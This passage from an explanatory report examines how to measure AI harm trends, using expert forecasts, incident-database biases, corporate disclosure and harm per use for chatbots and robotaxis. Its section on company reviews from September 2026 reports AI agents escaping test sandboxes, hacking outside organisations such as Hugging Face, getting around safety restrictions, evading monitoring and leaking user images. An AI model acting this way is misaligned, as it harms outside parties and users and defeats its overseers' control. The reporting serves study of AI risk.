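The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. With pragmatic mitigations, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between AI developers or states. No risk fell below 5%.

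This suggests experts think action would prevent a good deal of harm, though it doesn't show how much. Each scenario was only a sentence long, so the experts may have imagined very different policies. The mitigations could include voluntary steps by companies as well as governance intervention. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. The Delphi panel gave one type of risk a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave all AI-driven events together only about a 15% chance of passing a lower death threshold by 2031. Some of the gap may arise because the Delphi figure is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, and because the survey's definition of catastrophe includes damage to democracy and privacy. Even so, a gap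 this large is a reason not to rely on either number.

Estimates for still larger disasters depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed national security professionals for *AI and the Future of National Security*, and 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people by 2050.

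Forecasts depend heavily on the exact wording of the question. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, users gave an 80% chance to an AI malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is far above the 15% implied by the expert survey for almost the same period, even though the Metaculus question covers only malfunctions and requires more deaths. The most likely explanation is that its damage threshold is a hundred times lower.

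RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. An attack counted only if it made substantial use of AI, a credible body attributed it to a state, and it caused measurable disruption. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened. Forecasters made that estimate just before the deadline, so its accuracy is weak evidence of their skill. The result also provides little evidence about cyber incidents in general, because the strict conditions excluded attacks by criminals and failed attempts.

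### Forecasts of quantities

Two forecasts concern quantities that are more like an incident count. In the first, *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), the drug company Roche asked users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, how many healthcare incidents and hazards AIM would record from February to May 2026. The total for those months had risen 75%, from 59 in 2024 to 103 in 2025. On the question's opening day, the crowd gave a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134, an increase of 2% to 30%, and only a 2% chance to 165 or more. These forecasters expected the count to keep rising but much more slowly than the year before, though a first-day forecast may reflect only a few people's views.

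The second is the Forecasting Research Institute's question about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert predicted $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Those forecasts imply growth of about 14% and 22% a year, both slower than in recent years. The losses include crimes that involve no AI and exclude crimes that victims don't report, so they measure AI harm no better than the AIID does. Still, the forecasts show that experts can expect AI to make a problem worse without expecting it to grow as fast as it has recently.

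Forecasters have a mixed record on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025. The median forecasts for AI's scores on technical tests were mostly close, but forecasts of real-world effects were worse. The median forecaster expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

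The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They already expected AI to advance quickly, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Revenue is a rough guide to how much people use AI, so anyone who underestimates revenue by this much will probably underestimate exposure too.

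## How does reporting distort the trend?

A harm becomes a recorded incident only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public, and an editor or a program then records it. Few harms are recorded, and the proportion has probably changed since 2022, so recorded incidents can grow faster or more slowly than actual harms. Press attention and more thorough searching raise the count, while company secrecy, late reporting and fading public interest lower it. Nobody has measured the net effect across all kinds of AI harm.

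### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe how incidents reach a database as a funnel with six filters. No study has measured the filters individually, so the right-hand column below is a judgement about the most likely effect of each.

| Filter | A harm drops out if... | Does it bias the level or the trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | nobody notices it | Mostly the level, until someone starts looking systematically |
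| Attribution | nobody realises that AI was involved | Both, because people now suspect AI more readily |
| Recording | nobody writes it down, or the record disappears | Mostly the level |
| Disclosure | the people who know about it keep quiet | Mostly the level, until a scandal or a law makes them talk |
| Capture | the database misses the published report | Both, because editors' time and tools change and recent years are incomplete |
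| Scope | it doesn't fit the database's definition | Mostly the level, until the definition or its interpretation changes |

If a database records the same fraction of harms every year, its count is too low but its growth rate is correct. For example, if it always records 2% of harms, a rise from 1,000 harms to 1,500 appears as a rise from 20 incidents to 30, a 50% increase in both. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two years, because constant biases cancel out. But if the number of harms stays at 1,000 and the recorded share rises from 2% to 3%, the count also rises from 20 to 30, so the two cases look identical in the database.

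Small changes in the filters compound because a harm has to pass all six. Suppose each filter lets through half of what reaches it. Then one harm in 64, or about 1.6%, ends up in the database. If each filter lets through 55% instead, the share rises to about 2.8%, and the number of recorded harms grows by 77% without any additional harm.

The more incidents the AIID used to miss, the more of the recorded rise better reporting alone could explain. The database's yearly total went from under 100 before 2022 to 362 in 2025. Better reporting could account for that whole increase if the AIID used to record 2% of harms and now records a little over 7%, but not if it was already recording half. Deaths caused by robotaxis almost always make the news, so a rise in those entries probably reflects a rise in deaths. Victims of scam calls with cloned voices often tell no one, so better reporting could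 explain much more of a rise in those entries.

Mengesha and colleagues think harms are most likely to be reported when they are sudden, dramatic and new, clearly involve AI, and affect English speakers who can complain publicly. By contrast, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone ever naming the problem.

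These differences can distort the total even if no filter changes. For example, a database might always record 10% of deepfake scams and 1% of unfair automated decisions. If there are 1,000 scams and 9,000 unfair decisions in the first year, it records 100 + 90 = 190 entries. If there are 2,000 scams and 8,000 unfair decisions in the second year, it records 200 + 80 = 280. There are 10,000 harms in both years, but the number of entries rises by 47% because the mix has shifted towards scams, which are more visible. Something like this may have happened in the AIID, where generated images, voices and video now account for about half of all incidents. Tracking each type of harm separately avoids the problem.

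### Attention and wider definitions

Most AIID contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, according to Mengesha and colleagues. They therefore have more to submit when newspapers write more about AI harms. The database can also prompt news coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIID blog post from early 2026 that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a story about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale, and its headline called the informal post a study. Some readers of a story like that will recognise the next scam as a deepfake and report it.

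Media attention inflates AIM's counts further, because its four-day window can split an event that journalists keep returning to into several entries. Mengesha and colleagues report that, in the search for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, removing duplicates and general stories cut the total from eight entries to one case in 2024 and from 77 entries to three cases in 2025. This reduced the growth between the two years from almost tenfold to threefold.

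The AIID's twelve matches for 2025 included three safety tests of chatbots and three general stories. The other six were individual cases, up from two in 2024, which is again a threefold rise. These numbers are too small to establish a growth rate, but they show that the number of entries about a fashionable topic can grow much faster than the number of individual cases, even in a database with human editors.

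Abraham and colleagues tried to remove the effect of attention from the trend in the AIID's 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They used a regression to predict each month's count from how often people searched Google for "deepfake" and how popular the main deepfake programs were on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The part of the count that the regression left unexplained rose abruptly in March 2022, then stayed roughly level for 43 months. In this analysis, attention and the spread of the tools account for most of the surge.

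That probably overstates the role of attention. People also search for "deepfake" because a deepfake has just harmed someone, so a regression that controls for searches also removes some real growth in incidents. GitHub popularity is a poor measure of use, because most scammers don't star the software they run.

People have also become quicker to blame AI. Dozens of the AIID's titles from 2026 describe an image or video as "purportedly" AI-generated because nobody has confirmed how it was made. Ten years ago, viewers would have assumed that a faked photograph of a politician was made with Photoshop. Many of today's suspicions must be right, since AI tools are cheap and good, but growing suspicion raises the count whether or not it is correct.

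The definition of an incident can also change in practice without anyone rewriting it. Atherton's list of entries for February to April 2026 includes an Amazon van that got stuck on the Essex mudflats and a double-decker bus in Spokane whose navigation system sent it to a low bridge, injuring seven people. Satellite navigation was misdirecting drivers long before 2022, but few people then would have called the result an AI incident. If editors and journalists now apply the term to more kinds of software, old types of failure start to appear as new incidents.

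### The influence of a single editor

Atherton searched the local press in Kosovo for overlooked cases after seeing reports about AI-generated media around the country's election. Kosovo has only about 1.6 million people, but it accounts for 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. Six of the 15 date from the second half of 2025 and nine from 2026, so his search raised the totals for both years.

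The Kosovo cases also give a rough sense of how much the AIID misses elsewhere. If the whole world had as many entries per person as Kosovo gained in those three months, there would be about 75,000, but the AIID had only reached number 1618. The 75,000 figure is not an estimate, because Kosovo was going through a run of elections and may well have had more fake political videos than most places. But Kosovo had hardly any entries until one editor decided to look, and no one has yet looked in the same way at most other countries.

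Atherton had run similar searches across south-eastern Europe in the previous three months, when the AIID added 109 incidents. At least seven of the scams he found in Croatia and Bulgaria happened in 2023 or 2024. The number of new entries rose 36% from one quarter to the next, but that figure depends heavily on which sources he read and how long he spent on them.

A search of this sort probably adds more incidents to recent years than to earlier ones, because editors tend to start from a recent story and old articles are harder to find. If it covered every year equally well, it would bias only the level of the count, not the trend. Better tools also favor recent years. Mengesha and colleagues found that some contributors now use keyword alerts, language models and Google Translate to find cases in languages they don't read. Those tools make it easy to find a Mongolian scam video posted this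 year, but they do little to help find one from 2019 that has since gone offline.

The AIID is sensitive to such changes because so few people submit reports to it. *AI Incident Forecasting* notes that one person had compiled about half of the database's reports. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and Mengesha and colleagues attribute 84% of them to 123 named contributors. A famous incident can have dozens of reports, so the incident count might not halve if the most active contributor left. But a reader of the yearly totals could mistake any resulting drop for progress on safety.

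### Habituation and lag

Newspapers report things that are new. The first lawyer to file a brief full of invented cases made international news, but the thousandth will get little coverage, if any. As a type of harm becomes common, each case is less likely to reach a database, so the count can level off while the harm continues to grow. Mengesha and colleagues think that sexual deepfakes made without consent are already too common for incident reports to track, and that researchers should measure them with population surveys instead. Editors and reporters may have stopped treating ordinary deepfake cases as news, which could explain part of the flat stretch that Abraham and colleagues found for deepfakes after 2022.

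Delays in recording incidents have a more predictable effect, making the latest year look better than it was. Suppose 400 incidents worth recording happen in one year and 500 in the next. When someone compares the totals, editors have found 95% of the first year's incidents but only 70% of the second's. Recorded incidents therefore fall from 380 to 350, although actual incidents rose.

| | Earlier year | Latest year | Change |
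|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 400 | 500 | +25% |
| Share in the database so far | 95% | 70% | |
| Recorded incidents | 380 | 350 | −8% |

A real increase of 25% shows up as a fall of 8%. Once editors have found 95% of the second year's incidents as well, the total rises to 475 and the recorded increase is also 25%. The distortion comes from comparing a recent year with an earlier one that editors have had longer to search, so it fades with time, unlike the effect of a new editor or a wider definition.

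Late additions have already raised the AIID's 2025 total from the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI published to about 400, so the published figure was at most about 90% complete.

Some types of incident take longer to reach the news than others. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average gap of 170 days between event and news report. Their fitted curve implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports pulls the average up. For deepfakes since 2021, the median gap is one day. These figures cover only the delay before the press reports an event, and the AIID may not add it until much later. For example, a fake video of a Kosovo politician from August 2025 was not added until the following spring or summer, when Atherton went looking.

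Harms that come to light through the courts take especially long to be recorded. The May to July batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 that police allegedly based on a facial recognition match, an alleged scheme to fix petrol prices from 2022 and a stroke during sinus surgery in 2023. Such cases are always underrepresented in the most recent years, so fake videos appear to make up a larger share of recent AI harm than they will in hindsight. AIM, by contrast, tends to date an event by its news coverage. A harm that surfaces three years late is likely to count in the year of the lawsuit, so old harms can inflate AIM's latest total instead of being missing from it.

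### A test against mandatory crash reports

Most AI harms have no complete record to compare a database with. Self-driving car collisions in California are an exception. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, whether or not the press covers it. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's entries on self-driving cars, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but those dates span only 74.

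The AIID recorded zero to four incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. The two series were weakly correlated (0.123), with the AIID's ups and downs accounting for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Late news reports don't explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, at two months, and it was not statistically significant.

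They also tested whether the AIID could at least show what stage a problem had reached. They borrowed the idea from epidemiology and defined six phases, which run from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. A set of rules assigned each month to a phase according to the level and recent direction of the count. The phase based on the AIID matched the phase based on California's reports in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced a match in 9.7%. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

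**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected from guessing. The researchers also used an algorithm to find the dates when the pattern in each series changed. It found five in California's reports and three in the AIID's, and only two dates matched. For instance, the AIID showed no sign of a shift in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted road testing.

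This is the best available evidence that a news-based count can fail to follow the events it is supposed to record. It is weaker evidence about the yearly totals than it may seem, partly because the AIID had so few entries. California had at least one collision every month, but the AIID had no entries in more than half of the months, so the two could not match in phase in those months. If collisions averaged ten a month, with a standard deviation of five, even a random 7% sample of them would have an expected correlation of only about 0.4 with the monthly totals. The actual correlation is well below that, so small numbers probably explain much of the mismatch but not all of it.

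The two series also cover different incidents. California's reports include bumps too minor for newspapers to mention. The AIID accepts near harms without a collision, such as a robotaxi driving onto tram tracks, and its series appears to have included supervised Teslas and cars in other states. A monthly comparison also can't settle whether the AIID measures long-term growth accurately, because a database can miss every monthly swing and still show correctly that a problem has doubled in five years.

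Chance should distort the trend less in categories with more entries, such as deepfake scams. With 20 or 30 entries a month, one newsworthy case more or less hardly changes the total. But extra entries don't remove bias. If journalists lose interest in deepfakes, or an editor starts covering a new country, a category with 300 entries is distorted just as one with 75 would be. No authority requires anyone to report deepfakes, so researchers can't check which way that category is biased. The California result is therefore a reason to doubt the AIID's trend for scams, but it doesn't show that the trend is wrong. Abraham and colleagues suggest driver-assistance systems as a better test, since these cause more incidents than fully self-driving cars.

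The California data also make it possible to calculate crashes per mile, because companies there report how far their cars drive.

### What companies disclose

Companies that build or use AI often know about its failures before anyone else, but very little of what they know reaches the public record. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both developers and users of AI report too little.

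Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured the gap for companies listed on US stock exchanges. They could confidently link 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 to a listed US company, with 21 companies involved. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and special reports that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in the following 12 months.

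| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language covered both the technology and the harm in question in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few incidents that companies did disclose mostly involved large sums of money or formal legal proceedings, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors in connection with Cruise, its robotaxi business. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents in full to check for disclosures their keyword searches had missed, and found none.

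The companies may have acted legally. They have to tell investors about events that matter to the value of the business, and more than three quarters of the 307 incidents involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla or Microsoft. A chatbot's false answer can harm someone without affecting Alphabet's profits. Chincholikar and Chawla also searched only these filings, so a company that admitted a failure on its blog would still count as silent.

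Someone who relied on company filings would have learned of four of the 307 AI incidents in the study, which the researchers took from the AIID. The AIID therefore depends on journalists, victims and litigants to reveal corporate failures, and incidents that stay inside a company rarely reach it. Because all 307 incidents were already public, the study does not estimate how many remain hidden.

British companies also rarely disclose actual harms from AI. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports, most of them from 2020 to 2025, from 1,362 listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% to 41.2% over that period, but only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed an actual harm. If companies have left out nearly all real harms every year, the incident count is always too low, but these omissions can't have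 contributed much to its growth.

### The company reviews of September 2026

That began to change in 2026, at least among the developers of the most advanced models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic announced the results of a search for similar cases. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had hacked outside organisations. The company was looking specifically for models that had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off.

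Then, on 26 September, Axios published a much larger figure. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models had done something an independent evaluator would consider problematic. Mills's unnamed sources mentioned models that got around safety restrictions, escaped from test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. The sources expected the number of episodes to grow.

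Tens of thousands of logged episodes, set against the roughly 1,700 incidents in the AIID, don't show that the database misses more than nine in ten incidents, because much less has to happen for an episode to appear in a company's logs than for the AIID to list an incident. The episodes include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most are not known to have caused any harm outside the company. Some took place in tests that deliberately provoked the model to misbehave. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, and the AIID's editors would probably accept an attempt only if it harmed or nearly harmed something outside the test.

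The two sources also group events differently. Hundreds of agents worked together in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI's logs presumably contain many separate actions by them, but the AIID lists the breach as a single incident (Incident 1604).

Some of the episodes clearly belong in an incident database. OpenAI's agents, for example, leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. The reviews therefore prove that unrecorded incidents exist, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of the other episodes would qualify. The reviews also can't show whether such incidents are becoming more common, because the companies had not searched their logs this way before. A first search finds months of old episodes at once, just as a new screening programme finds cancers that patients have had for years.

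*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned about these cases through outside researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and voluntary announcements by AI developers. It adds that, according to state officials, even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. What becomes public therefore still depends largely on what a few companies choose to look for and reveal. If OpenAI and Anthropic published details of 20,000 episodes and just 1% of them met the AIID's definition of an incident, its editors would have 200 new incidents to add, even if the models behaved no worse than before. That is more than half the total Stanford HAI counted for all of 2025.

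## Is AI doing more harm per use, or only being used more?

In the two areas with the best data on use, AI seems to be doing less harm per use but more harm in total. US chatbots gave harmful answers in a smaller share of conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025 than in 2024, and self-driving cars crashed less often per mile. But use of both roughly tripled, so the numbers of harmful answers and crashes still rose. The evidence on deepfakes is much weaker, and nobody has a usable measure of exposure for scams or cyberattacks.

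Only a few studies divide harm by exposure. Exposure is usually harder to estimate than harm, because AI companies rarely publish how much people use their products or what they use them for.

### Four kinds of trend

Mengesha and colleagues classify a type of AI harm by whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling. They start with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count as harm and over what period. The wording determines what counts as exposure. For example, the risk of a wrongful arrest through facial recognition could be measured per police search, per arrest or per resident.

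| Class | Exposure | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rises or stays level | Rises | Rises |
| Mitigating | Rises | Falls or stays level | Can rise or fall |
| Concentrating | Falls | Rises or stays level | Can rise or fall |
| Receding | Falls or stays level | Falls | Falls |

If the evidence can't settle both trends, they call the question unclassifiable.

The "mitigating" class includes cases in which total harm rises, so the label sounds more reassuring than it should. The classes also don't account for scale, so a receding harm can still be large.

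### Chatbots and self-harm

In Mengesha and colleagues' estimates, US conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million. Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per use:

**(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) = 1.67 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.56**

Harm per use therefore fell to about 56% of its 2024 level. The paper inverts the division, writing 3/1.7 = 0.55 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer is correct apart from rounding.

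No company publishes the number of these conversations, so the researchers estimated it in four steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the US.
2. They divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start and 243 million at the end.
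3. They multiplied by 0.15%, which is OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For December 2025, that makes about 365,000 conversations a week.
4. They applied OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT's default model at the time. These implied that about 60% of the conversations were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

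Errors in the first three steps matter less than they seem, because dividing harm by exposure mostly cancels any error in the number of conversations. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying each month's conversations by the harmful share. The 33% for 2025 is an average of the shares in step four, weighted towards the busier months late in the year. The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's finding that GPT-5, which it released in August 2025 and updated that October, gave far fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o.

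The weakest assumption is that OpenAI's results apply so widely. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it called challenging, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. It published no results for models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the figure for early 2024 is an extrapolation. Models also tend to get worse over long conversations, and many of the reported suicides followed exchanges of thousands of messages.

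Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that every other company's chatbots were as safe as ChatGPT and improved on the same dates. That assumption is doubtful for services like Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are built to engage users and agree with them. These services are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases.

Even if other companies' chatbots had not improved at all in 2025, harm per use would still have fallen, by about 28% instead of 44%. There would have been roughly 5.2 million harmful conversations that year instead of 4 million, and the harmful share would have been about 43%, still well below 60%.

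The yearly totals also don't show a reversal during 2025. If we fill in the months between the known user figures, as the researchers did, total harm rose until the summer and then fell by around 80%, from about 150,000 harmful conversations a week in July to about 29,000 in December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period. If the harmful share stayed at 8%, it would take 50 million relevant conversations a year, about four times the 2025 number, to produce 4 million harmful ones again.

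The researchers give a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". They assumed each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew thousands of random values from those ranges and classified each result. Finally, they moved weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagreed about the direction of a trend. Without this adjustment, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that harm per use fell.

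Neither number accounts for much of the main uncertainty, which is how well OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations with ChatGPT and its competitors. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although both estimates come from the same user figures, and its ranges are rough judgements.

### Self-driving cars

The data on self-driving cars are much better, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and some companies publish their mileage. Crash reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues compared these reports with their estimates of the distance self-driving vehicles drove, about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, even though their number nearly doubled. The researchers give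 "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

The least reliable figure here is the mileage for 2025. Industry totals ran only to May, so the researchers estimated the full-year total from the miles driven by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, and two measures of its share of the industry. These were its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%), which is a poor substitute for share of miles. Using only the first would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using only the second would give about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so it seems fairly safe to say that the rate fell, but the size of the fall is less certain.

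Abraham and colleagues found weaker evidence of a decline over a longer period. They divided the AIID's monthly self-driving incidents by the autonomous miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024. The number of incidents was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. The fall was not statistically significant, since a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant (p = 0.274).

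They take the result to suggest that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the incidents. That is plausible, but this test doesn't establish it. Another regression in the same paper, which also adjusts for miles, shows a clearly significant fall (p < 0.001), so the strength of the finding depends on the method. Both analyses also rely on AIID counts, which tracked California's mandatory crash reports poorly.

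Several newer studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. One of them, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

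The gap varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small (Carrier Management, 2026). Teoh and his co-authors had to match two sets of records with different reporting rules, which they describe as the main difficulty in such comparisons. IIHS also says the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

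Waymo's published figures cover a longer period. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Outsiders can check the crash data because they come from mandatory federal reports, but Waymo chose how to adjust the benchmark. For example, it raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the gap would be about 74%.

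These comparisons show that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but not that they are getting safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 study of crash types, cites earlier research that put Waymo's injury crash rate 80% below the human benchmark over its first 7.1 million miles. Waymo reported a gap of 82% at both about 170 million and 271 million miles. These figures are only a rough guide to the trend because the benchmark changes as the company enters new cities, but they show little sign of recent improvement.

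That doesn't contradict the falling rate in NHTSA's reports, which cover other companies and mostly concern property damage. Many of the crashes are very minor. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

If Waymo's injury rate has levelled off, its injury crashes will grow in proportion to its mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance pricing, puts the company's total mileage at 170.7 million by December 2025. Waymo therefore drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would have had about 67 in those six months, compared with about 114 in all the years before.

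The number of incidents can rise even when the rate per use is falling. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

An incident database also leaves out the crashes that robotaxis prevent. In 271 million miles, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, while drivers at the human benchmark rate would have had about 1,020. The AIID could record Waymo's 180 crashes as AI incidents, but it has no entries for the roughly 840 that were avoided. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting the harm that an AI system avoids from the harm it causes. For Waymo, this subtraction assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles.

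Waymo may not be typical of the industry. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, studies of crashes per mile can cover only the companies that publish their mileage. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage.

### An index for the most advanced AI

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to measure incidents per unit of use for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the products built on them), similar to deaths per mile for driving. They didn't have enough data to estimate this rate, so they compared how fast incidents and use had grown since 2023.

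Their incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in its first year where possible:

- incidents in the AIID that involve generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's reports of illegal or abusive content and the action it took;
- Anthropic's account bans and its reports of child sexual abuse material;
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI.

Their usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that AI models process, and business spending on model access. Business spending counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

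Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index rose 19.3-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, so its incident index used only the companies' own figures. The researchers attribute that result partly to missing data for 2023.

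These tests show that no single series drives the result, but they can't detect a bias that several series share. Some of the comparisons between individual series suggest that there is one:

| Incidents compared with use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Final ratio (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index, 2023–2025 | × 3.8 | × 19.3 | 20% |
| AIID incidents and business spending, 2023–2025 | about × 2 | about × 25 | 9% |
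| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | about × 3 | about × 25 | 12% |
| OpenAI's content reports and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | × 5.1 | × 5.8 | 88% |

The ratio fell steeply where the incidents came from news reports or courts, but barely fell in the only comparison that used the same company's data for both incidents and use. One explanation is that journalists, AIID editors and lawyers can't handle 20 times as many cases after two years, even if harm grows that much. Trout and colleagues also think under-reporting has grown, and that it has lowered the AIID's count much more than growing media attention has raised it.

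If harm per use had not changed, the share of incidents reaching the index would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level to produce this result. The AIID series only doubled, so its share would have had to fall to about a tenth. Drops that large in two years are possible for a database that depends on a few contributors, but there is no direct evidence of them.

OpenAI's figures, by contrast, can overstate harm. A company that invests in moderation finds more abuse, so its reports can rise without any increase in harm. OpenAI's figures also include content that it removed before anyone was hurt. Harm per message may therefore have fallen by more than the 12% in the table.

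The usage index probably grew faster than the number of occasions on which someone could come to harm, because newer models generate far more text to answer the same question and Google now runs AI on ordinary searches. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues' figures. If use had also grown sixfold, rather than 19-fold as in the index, the ratio of incidents to use would have fallen by roughly 40%. But the number of users probably understates the growth in use, because people also use chatbots more often than before.

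The study's sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, and his co-authors include people from QBE, Generali, Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. A falling rate of incidents supports their argument that insurers could profitably cover AI. But the researchers also warn that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They acknowledge the index's weaknesses and call its finding directional rather than definitive.

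### Deepfakes

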